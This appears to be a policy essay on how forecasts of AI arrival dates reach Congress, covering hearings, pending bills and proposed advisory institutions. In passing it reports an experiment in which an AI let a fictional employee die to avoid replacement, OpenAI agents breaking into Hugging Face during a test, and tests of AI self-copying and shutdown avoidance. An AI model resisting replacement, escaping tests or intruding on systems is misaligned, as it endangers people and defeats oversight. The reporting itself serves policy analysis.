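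Partisanship does not explain the fusion case, because both parties supported the research. Congress nonetheless wrote a date into the 1980 law without the funding condition attached to it. Vivalt and Coville found that policymakers give more weight to good news than to bad, which might explain why members kept the date and dropped the Buchsbaum panel's doubts. But Hjort and colleagues found no such tendency among mayors. Members may instead have understood the doubts and left them out to bargain for money. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving legislators a forecast such as "50 percent by 2040 with full funding, 10 percent without it" and asking them a week later what the experts had said. None of these researchers tested a conditional forecast, or any forecast of when a new technology such as advanced AI would arrive.

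## How forecasts of advanced AI reach Congress

Members of Congress now hear AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a stated capability) that differ by more than twenty years. On November 10, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote it for the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Six months earlier, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) had put the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050. The institute regularly polls a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers.

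### How much of the gap is a matter of definition

The 2027 forecast concerns a "superhuman AI researcher", which roughly means that an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The system only has to excel at one kind of work inside one company, and it need not be for sale. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

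The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a broader system, one that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. Panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, then estimated the year this would happen if it did. Their dates therefore include the time the panel would need to reach agreement.

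The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of agreement before 2100, and the 2050 date assumes this happens. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, which puts the date with even odds in the late 2050s. These figures are rough, because medians of different people's answers don't combine exactly. A footnote in the institute's post describes the milestone differently, as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, so even a careful reader could quote the wrong definition.

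Lifland and colleagues also made a forecast that is more comparable to the panel's. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a higher standard of skill than the panel's, although the system need not be cheap or on sale. The panel gave its own milestone a chance of about 20 percent by 2039. The 2027 and 2050 dates therefore refer to different things, but most of the disagreement remains after accounting for that. It is probably about whether AI that does AI research will speed up progress so much that the broader abilities follow within months.

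Part of the gap comes from the dates of the surveys and estimates. The panel answered between April 20 and May 11. Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecast mainly because of a November report by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined set of tests, and guessed that AI itself now caused about 80 percent of the extra speed. On those figures, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before (80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of AI speeding up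 progress that much by November.

METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed, depending on its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modeling errors. Their simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

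Recent events suggest that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has underestimated the pace of AI progress. In its spring survey, experts expected the best AI of 2026 to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) noted that by September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had resolved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a machine-verified proof. This came much earlier than most of the panel seems to have expected, though success in mathematics does not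 show that AI will soon do every office job.

| Source | Milestone | Condition | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that replaces the best AI researchers | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | None stated separately | 35–65% before 2028 |
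| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI better than most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | The panel agrees before 2100 that it exists (80% chance) | Median of 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | The same | Median of 2047 |

Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, had less reason than AI company staff to favor an early date, but the date they gave was close to the experts'.

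### How a date changed between two hearings

Company executives raised the risks of advanced AI with Congress early, without giving dates. In 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" and proposed an agency to license powerful AI, according to a report quoted by Zvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. That December, Senate leaders held a forum called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" as part of a series. The guests included the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who drew on testimony he had given in July (Russell 2023, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*). Another guest, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, recalled that participants could submit up to five pages beforehand. Bourgon used his submission to argue that people should expect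 to lose control to very capable AI, and to explain what it would take to prevent that (Bourgon 2023, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*).

By 2025 witnesses were discussing AGI as a matter of national security. In March, Jim Mitre of the think tank RAND presented *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) to a Senate subcommittee. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025). He described it as a major advance on existing systems, like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

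Clark's forecast gave Congress a date, but the forecast is hard to check. He did not say how likely it was, and he gave no test for recognizing a country of geniuses. Something may also be "buildable" without anyone building it. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official from the advocacy group AI Policy Network, was more careful at the same hearing. He said that nobody knew when AGI might arrive, but that people in San Francisco increasingly expected it sooner than anyone was ready for.

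Members responded mainly to the danger. The House Select Committee on the CCP's official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records that Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a film clip that he said showed "a rogue AI army" from *The Matrix*. He also asked Clark about an experiment in which an AI had let a fictional employee die to avoid being replaced. Clark replied that researchers put models into extreme situations to study them. "So the answer is yes," Krishnamoorthi said, then added "in this case". Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, told Beall that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now", according to the newsletter Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that anyone who felt no urgency was "not paying attention". Urgency is a reasonable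 response to a forecast of a year or two, but a member could feel it without knowing who made the forecast or how sure anyone was.

Clark once used his forecast to judge a proposed law, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Congress later dropped. When Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked about the ban, Clark said that powerful AI was coming soon and that blocking the states without a federal law would create a vacuum, according to the commentator Zvi in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. If powerful AI became possible in 2027, as Clark forecast, the ban would have continued for about eight years afterward.

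Within three months, a witness at another hearing had strengthened Clark's forecast. In September 2025, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told a House Oversight subcommittee that Clark "expects transformative AI to arrive" as early as late 2026 or the start of 2027, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025). Clark had said only that such AI "could be buildable" by then.

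John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, misstated Hammond's forecast during the hearing. The chairwoman, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, had said that Elon Musk expected the "singularity", the point at which AI can build its own successors, as early as 2026. Hammond called 2026 "a pretty aggressive expectation". He thought AI would cross that threshold during the decade and leaned toward 2029. Some minutes later McGuire, who had asked for quick answers, told him, "you said you think singularity, based on your experience, will be 2026." McGuire then asked another witness for a date, so Hammond had no opening to correct him. A reader who finds only McGuire's question in the transcript would attribute Musk's forecast to Hammond.

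Speakers at the same hearing also raised the possibility of a slower arrival, but without giving a specific year or probability. Mace mentioned experts who thought the singularity was "decades away", if it was possible at all. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, whom the Democrats had invited, told McGuire only that it would take longer than 2026. Members therefore heard a specific year for an early arrival but only general doubts about it, although the doubters could have given probabilities too.

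Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, with one ending in which companies race ahead and another in which they slow down. In November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year but that their medians were somewhat later. This means they gave less than even odds of superhuman AI arriving by the end of 2027, which most people who hear the title will not know.

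### From fears to incidents

At a House Oversight roundtable on April 16, 2026, members discussed AI's dangers with hardly any reference to forecasts. Nobody quoted in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, gave a probability. Min, a California Democrat, said, "I fear that we're going to have a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for effects that people would feel "very soon". Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire". Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but urged the government to fund safety research.

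Members were also worried about Anthropic's new Mythos model, which the company was withholding from most customers because of its skill at hacking. A committee can use an event like this more easily than a forecast, because members can accept that it happened without agreeing about the future. Congress had several such events to respond to in September 2026, including the resignation of an AI researcher, Jacob Coxon, who accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. International Business Times' *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026), whose headline gave a year but no probability, reported that lawmakers were demanding action. Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues from both parties to a private briefing by the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton and two others (The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*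 (2026)). Senators could question experts more freely in private, but the public could not check how senators understood the answers.

On September 30, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" because hundreds of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) page lists witnesses from METR and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, thought companies could build fully automated AI researchers within two years.

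Kokotajlo gave the senators a forecast in nearly the form they needed. He described the milestone, AI companies automating their own research, and put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2028 at "about 50%" (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He said it was unclear when companies would succeed and that the number was his personal guess. The senators' debate turned to whether slowing down would help China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that censors the internet would let AI agents run loose. This was a sensible debate, but senators could have made the same arguments whether they thought the milestone was two years away or twenty.

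Six weeks later Kokotajlo and his colleagues called 2027 likely, so the estimate in the hearing record was out of date. The witness was not at fault, because METR's report had not yet appeared. Congress does not correct a hearing record when a witness changes an estimate, and a member may quote the old one for years.

### What the bills assume about time

By December 2026, members had proposed several bills on the most advanced AI, but Congress had passed none. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. *Reason* magazine argued in November that the ban would criminalize AI that people already use. Members can define a ban by what a system can do without agreeing on a date, but to list precursors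 they must judge how near the danger is. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 will see an ordinary product where someone who expects it in 2028 sees a precursor.

Three other proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to "The strongest AI bills yet", an article that Transformer published in December 2026. They imply different views about when danger begins:

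- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. This suits a Congress that expects to have time to learn from evaluations before it decides what to require.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Its main checkpoint would come too late for Kokotajlo's scenario, in which a company uses AI internally to build better AI before it sells anything.
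- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it passed, and this delay can be compared with the forecasts. If the new Congress passed the draft in January 2027, most measures would start in July 2028. If it passed the draft at the end of 2027, they would start in the middle of 2029. For the measures to start before 2028, Congress would have had to pass the draft by the end of June 2026.

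| Forecast | If Congress passes the draft in January 2027 | If Congress passes it in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: AI researchers likely in 2027 | Probably too late | Too late |
| Slowest simple method of Lifland and colleagues: mid-2028 | About the same time | About a year late |
| Kokotajlo, September: 50% by the end of 2028 | Somewhat better than even odds of being in time | Worse than even odds |
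| Forecasting Research Institute experts: roughly 20% by 2039 for broader AI | Very probably in time | Very probably in time |

The last row deserves less weight than it seems to because the panel forecast a broader milestone, which could come years after companies automate AI research.

The best argument for the delay is that a new regulator needs time to hire people who can evaluate advanced models and to write rules that companies can follow, so a law that took effect at once might be unenforceable. Congress also has some reason to avoid fixing rules too soon, because in 1977 the estimated risks of genetic engineering fell while the bills were in committee. Forecasts of advanced AI, however, have not moved steadily in either direction. If the forecasts that it will arrive soon are right, Congress would use up the available time waiting for better evidence. Lawmakers could start some parts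 of the bill earlier, such as reporting and access for evaluators, which need less preparation than a system for limiting capabilities and would produce evidence about which forecast is right.

Congress can also affect whether a forecast comes true. Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the SAFE AI draft would let the government impose one, and the Sanders bill would require one. If Congress passed such a law and the 2027 milestone didn't arrive, members could not fairly conclude that the forecasters had been wrong. The engineers in the drilling example faced the same difficulty, since the date of their plant depended on how much money Congress provided. A careful forecast for lawmakers would give probabilities both with and without the law, but Lifland and colleagues gave only those without it.

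### Alarm, hype and what insiders know

Critics say the people who make these forecasts have an interest in them. In October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to "alarmism without solutions" and said that AI companies must take responsibility for their risks (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). At the June 2025 hearing Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark how Anthropic managed conflicts of interest, given its staff's ties to the Biden administration and to a foundation. Clark answered that the company wanted to win the race and make technology that people could rely on.

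These forecasters have a stake in their estimates. An early date makes an AI company look more valuable and makes requests to Congress more urgent. In the written addendum to his testimony, Clark asked the government to buy AI directly from companies like his and estimated that the country needed 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027. Hobbhahn recommended stronger monitoring of AI, and Apollo offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Kokotajlo's nonprofit doesn't sell AI, but it campaigns for a pause, which an early date supports. These interests are a reason to check the estimates but not to discard them, as was true of the fusion scientists, whose budgets depended on their forecasts.

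AI companies also have interests that discourage alarm. Altman, who had proposed licensing in 2023, told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", according to the report that Zvi quoted. He had reason to keep talking about AI's power but not to encourage rules that could delay his products. In his account of the June hearing, Zvi criticized Clark for playing down the dangers. When a member asked about jobs, Clark talked about helping workers adjust and didn't mention a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that AI could automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Zvi thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, so he wanted a starker warning than most observers would. Still, Clark's answer shows that a company can have reasons to understate a forecast to Congress, even while it publicizes one elsewhere.

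A forecaster's record is better evidence than their motives. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. People who only wanted to frighten Congress would have had little reason to publish a grade showing that they had predicted too fast a pace. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. For example, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and described "huge weaknesses" in an earlier method.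 These changes are evidence of honesty, but a forecast that has moved this much in two years could move again, and members should treat the November forecast as provisional.

FutureSearch also noted that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions and that those who do seldom update them, which matters because committees tend to call famous people to testify. Unlike Clark, Kokotajlo attached a probability to his date, so only his forecast can help a member compare the chance of needing a law with the time the law would take to come into effect.

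The usual reply to charges of self-interest is that insiders know most, which is partly right. METR could not have measured Anthropic's recent progress from public information, and in August even Kokotajlo's team, working mostly from outside, thought such progress very unlikely. But insiders mainly know about the present. They can see how fast the latest models are improving, but they still have to guess whether the improvement will continue, spread to other kinds of work or run into a shortage of chips. METR used the words "We guess" for its 80 percent figure, the step in its estimate that mattered most to the new forecast.

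Insiders also decide what Congress can see. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence, according to 凤凰网. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let METR investigate only one of several incidents and gave it six days on the premises, Kokotajlo told the senators. Senators had a similar problem with the O'Neill panel's report on Safeguard, which the Pentagon cited before letting them read it. Anthropic may have good commercial or security reasons for keeping some of the evidence private, but a committee could still ask to examine it in a closed session, with staff who can judge whether it supports METR's conclusion.

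## Institutions that could help lawmakers reason about AI timelines

Kokotajlo's September estimate was out of date six weeks after he gave it to the Senate, and nobody in Congress had the job of telling senators so. Several proposals would create that job or make it less necessary. Congress can judge them against five ways in which forecasts have gone wrong before:

- Someone drops a condition. In 1980 Congress set a date for fusion power but left the budget increases it depended on in the law's findings.
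- Officials report advice selectively. In 1970 John Foster told senators that a confidential panel had approved the Safeguard equipment, without mentioning that the panel thought a better design was possible.
- Nobody reconciles the assumptions. Wohlstetter expected 5 percent of the Minutemen to survive and Rathjens at least 25 percent, and senators had no staff who could explain the gap.
- Estimates change while a bill is pending, as they did for genetic engineering in 1977.
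- Nobody uses the report. OTA served a few committees well, but most members had little contact with it and little reason to defend it in 1995.

| Proposal | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| A restored assessment office | Questions from members and committees | Quick answers and longer assessments |
| A fixed-format estimate | A bill that a committee has approved | A short statement of probabilities, dates and conditions |
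| A panel of scored forecasters | Questions with a clear test and a closing date | Probabilities, and a record of each forecaster's accuracy |
| Structured disagreement | Experts who disagree | The observations that would change each expert's estimate |
| Capability triggers | Test results for an AI system | A legal duty that starts when a system passes a threshold |
| A shared scientific review | Published research | A summary of what scientists know and dispute |

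### A new office with a two-week deadline

On October 29, 2026, Representative Mark Takano introduced the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act with Don Beyer, Sean Casten of Illinois, Bill Foster of Illinois and Jay Obernolte of California, the only Republican. The bill would revive OTA under a new name. In the sponsors' announcement, Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Casten said that he could evaluate energy technologies himself but could not claim the same expertise on cybersecurity. Takano's 2019 version also had only one Republican cosponsor, along with fifty Democrats, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Technology booms as congressional scrutiny withers* (2026).

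The office would have to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). It could hire scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year, and would coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicating their work. It would also write long assessments, as OTA did. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* presents this combination as the main difference from GAO, which mostly evaluates existing programs, and CRS, which has to cover every subject before Congress.

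An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), set out more of the procedure. As in the 2019 bill, any member could have requested a study, but the office would have tried to do equal numbers for each party. It would have had to publish every analysis and, as far as practicable, tell members how it had decided on their requests. Party leaders in each chamber would have jointly chosen the board, which would have met once a year to hear what members wanted studied and reported to the appropriators how many requests came in and what became of them.

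Under rules like these, the office would be most useful for reconciling the assumptions behind different forecasts. A member could ask why one group expects advanced AI in 2027 and another in 2050. Within two weeks, the office could find that the two groups were forecasting different things, because they published their definitions. Judging whether AI will speed up its own development would take longer and require the long assessments. Peter Blair, the former OTA manager, told Statecraft that a new office should offer "a blend" of quick replies and full studies.

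The rules would also help generate requests, since a new member could ask a question without going through a committee chair. But treating the parties equally could cause trouble. If Democrats sent in thirty requests and Republicans three, the office would have to leave most of the Democrats' requests unanswered or look for Republicans who wanted a study. Warner criticized OTA's staff in 1984 for seeking requests in this way.

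The quick answers could make selective reporting easier, because staff could brief a member privately without the board's review, and the member could then repeat only half of a careful answer in a hearing. The office could prevent this by publishing a short version of each answer on AI forecasts after a few days. Staff on leave from AI companies would be another risk. They would know more about current systems than anyone else in Congress, but they might be judging forecasts made by an employer they would return to within a year.

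The 2023 bill did not require the office to revise an assessment when the evidence changed, so a finished report would have become outdated, as OTA's did. The office could have sent out preliminary findings, which would have helped the Senate in 1977.

The new bill specifies no funding. In *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano* (2024), Takano asked appropriators for $6 million. The groups that signed the R Street Institute's coalition letter want $20 million and put OTA's budget in its last full year at $48 million in today's dollars. Six million dollars is about an eighth of that budget, too little for an office to both answer every member within two weeks and write long assessments.

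Congress also has two cheaper models to consider, both drafted by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up. The commission's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would give GAO's technology assessment team its own legal basis for ten years and $13.4 million a year. At the start of each Congress, the team would tell members which subjects it could analyze for them, a simple way to reach new members who have never heard of it.

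The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a congressional science and technology advisor, much like the one the National Academy of Public Administration proposed in 2019. Federal agencies would have to give the advisor any information requested unless a law forbade it. With that power, an advisor could have obtained the O'Neill panel's report on Safeguard, or the design of Golden Dome, without waiting for officials to volunteer it. But the Speaker and the president pro tempore of the Senate, who normally belong to their chambers' majority parties, would appoint the advisor, and either chamber could dismiss the advisor by its own vote. The advisor would therefore mainly have to satisfy the majority, whereas OTA's experts had to satisfy both parties to keep their jobs. The advisor would also organize monthly briefings with contributions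 from technology executives, which would give their companies another way to present their own forecasts.

### An estimate attached to every bill

OTA depended on someone wanting its work, but the law requires the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. CBO publishes about a thousand of these estimates a year (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). Its analysts have to explain the basis for each estimate, and they make no recommendations. CBO also explains why it has revised its budget projections and reports how accurate they were.

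Congress could require a similar statement for any bill that depends on when a technology will arrive. For the drilling program, it might look like this:

| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Event | A pilot plant supplies electricity for 30 days |
| If Congress provides $400 million a year | 50 percent by 2040 |
| If Congress provides $100 million a year | 10 percent by 2040 |
| Disagreement | Two of nine engineers give less than 5 percent at any budget, because they expect the casing to fail |
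| Who commissioned the forecast | The agency that would run the program |
| Evidence expected soon | A test of the casing at full heat |
| Next revision | When the appropriation becomes law, then every January |

Staff who don't work for the sponsor would fill in the form, which would make selective reporting harder. A sponsor could still quote only the 50 percent figure, but any opponent could point to the next line. The last entry would cover changes in the estimates, so appropriators in 1984 would have had a revised fusion date instead of one that had assumed much larger budgets. For an AI bill, the form would give the probability of the milestone with and without the law.

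The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates a bill's cost as a single figure near the middle of the likely outcomes, according to its *CBO Explains Common Sources of Uncertainty in Cost Estimates for Legislation* (2025). NTU's *Further Improving CBO's Cost Estimate Reports* attributes this practice to Congress's need for one number to enforce its budget rules. The economist Charles Manski, who commented on a draft of CBO's explanation, has argued for years that such figures convey far more certainty than analysts have and that CBO should publish ranges. A statement on AI timelines could give ranges from the start, because no budget rule would depend on it.

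The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) can calculate ranges for its budget projections only because it has a long record. In 2005 it used the errors in 23 of its own projections since 1981 to draw a range with a 90 percent chance of containing the actual result. It also uses past records to estimate the cost of rare events. For a 2023 railway safety bill, analysts used the Transportation Department's data to estimate about 80 spills of hazardous materials a year at an average cost of $230,000, or about $18 million a year. Nobody has comparable records for the arrival of AI that can replace AI researchers, so CBO's staff would have to report other people's forecasts and explain why they differ. Douglas Elmendorf, then CBO's director, also warned in *Communicating Uncertainty in Budgetary and Economic Estimates* (2014) that there were important limits on CBO's ability to quantify uncertainty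 and to help legislators use the result.

CBO's formal estimates also arrive late, after a committee has approved the bill. By then members have usually chosen their dates and their side. CBO makes up for this by giving committees thousands of informal answers a year while they are drafting bills, and the staff who prepared timing statements would also have to advise committees at that stage.

### Forecasters with a score

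Experts who have never had their forecasts checked can be confident at no cost. A standing panel would answer short-term questions for Congress all the time, and staff would score the answers. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. In its common form, the score for one yes-or-no question is

*B* = (*f* − *o*)²

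where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The table shows two invented forecasters answering four invented questions about what will happen by the end of a year.

| Event | Did it happen? | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI completes a full day's programming task in a stated test | Yes | 80%, score 0.04 | 100%, score 0 |
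| A company reports that an AI agent escaped a test environment | Yes | 60%, score 0.16 | 100%, score 0 |
| Congress passes a law on advanced AI | No | 30%, score 0.09 | 100%, score 1 |
| One data center uses more than two gigawatts | No | 10%, score 0.01 | 0%, score 0 |
| Average | | 0.075 | 0.25 |

The bold forecaster was right about three events out of four but did no better than someone who said 50 percent every time, because one certain prediction failed. The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *f*, the expected score is

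(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

and this is lowest when *f* equals *p*. A witness who exaggerated to get attention would expect a worse record.

The panel could include AI systems as well as people, and staff could score both the same way. A committee could then ask the systems for a new probability every morning while a bill was pending. But some of the systems would run on models from companies the bill would regulate, so the panel should still include some people.

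Scores are much less informative on the questions that matter most. Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 this decade, and forecasters who are good at questions about next month may not be good at questions about the next twenty years. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. If Congress gives the drilling program $100 million a year, nobody will ever learn whether 50 percent was the right forecast for $400 million.

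Forecasts of unprecedented disasters are the hardest to score. Suppose the true probability of some catastrophe is one in a thousand each year, and one forecaster says so while another says one in a hundred. By the formula above, the second forecaster's expected score is worse by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. It would take hundreds of questions like this to tell the two apart, and staff could settle a question about a given catastrophe only once a year. After ten years without a catastrophe, the second forecaster could fairly reply that their estimate also gave a 90 percent chance of that outcome. The objection that AI has no track record is therefore correct about catastrophes and partly correct about distant dates.

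The Forecasting Research Institute's experts seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would reach one intermediate step, managing longer programming tasks. This does not prove that their 2050 date is wrong, but a senator who knew about the error would have reason to ask whether they were underestimating the pace of AI progress in general.

### Experts who say what would change their minds

A committee can ask experts who disagree to jointly write down what they disagree about and what evidence would change their minds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called a similar practice among researchers adversarial collaboration. The usual hearing produces two opposing statements and a few minutes of questions, but no list of evidence to watch for.

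A committee could ask each expert for the probability of a milestone, an observation that might occur within a year or two, and what the probability would become if the observation did or did not occur. Staff could use simple arithmetic to check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose an expert puts the chance that AI will replace AI researchers by 2030 at 10 percent and would raise it to 30 percent if an outside evaluator found that AI had tripled a company's rate of progress. If the expert thinks that finding has a 20 percent chance of occurring, the probability without it has to be 5 percent, because 0.2 × 30 percent plus 0.8 × 5 percent is 10 percent. The committee could point out the inconsistency if an expert would raise the estimate after the finding but not lower it without one.

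Asking forecasters what they expect to see by a given date would have helped in 1969. Wohlstetter's estimate depended on the Soviet Union putting several accurate, separately aimed warheads on each SS-9. If senators had asked him what he expected to see by the end of 1971, he would probably have named a test of such warheads, and the United States had confirmed none by then. Senators voting on more Safeguard sites could then have asked him for a new estimate.

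The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's November report, which shows that an observation can change their forecasts. Congress has no comparable commitment from the experts who expect a much later date.

The best evidence on the method is discouraging, however. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) by 2100. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance at 20 percent. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups spent weeks looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut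 down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. Neither group moved much toward the other during the study.

Experts on timelines may do better because faster AI research is easier to observe in advance than a catastrophe by 2100. If they do not, the committee would still learn that no evidence likely to appear before the next election would settle the matter, which is useful to know before voting to wait for more evidence. The method would work badly if the chair picked a weak opponent for a favored expert. Letting each party choose an expert would not solve this when both parties like the technology, as they did with fusion, so staff should look for experts who think the forecast is wrong.

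### Duties that start with a test result

Lawmakers who cannot agree on when AI will reach a certain ability might agree on what should happen when it does. For example, a law could require outside audits once any company's system passed a stated test. A member who expects a system to pass in 2027 and one who expects it in 2050 could vote for the same bill, and the second would expect it to cost companies nothing for decades. Because the condition would be the operative part of the law, it could not be left out. Scientists took a similar approach at Asilomar, where they assigned precautions to types of experiment rather than to dates.

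The European Union's AI Act already has a simple trigger. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ basic calculations to train it. The developer then has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Calculations are easy to count, and a developer knows the total in advance, but they measure the effort put into training, not the model's ability. Engineers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of calculations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the systems lawmakers meant to cover.

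AI companies have adopted policies that call for stronger safeguards when their models reach certain abilities. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced stricter security for its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model had crossed that threshold. Acting without proof is sensible when tests are imprecise, since waiting for proof would mean waiting until the danger was present. But a company can rewrite its own policy, so Congress would have to put such a rule into law for it to last.

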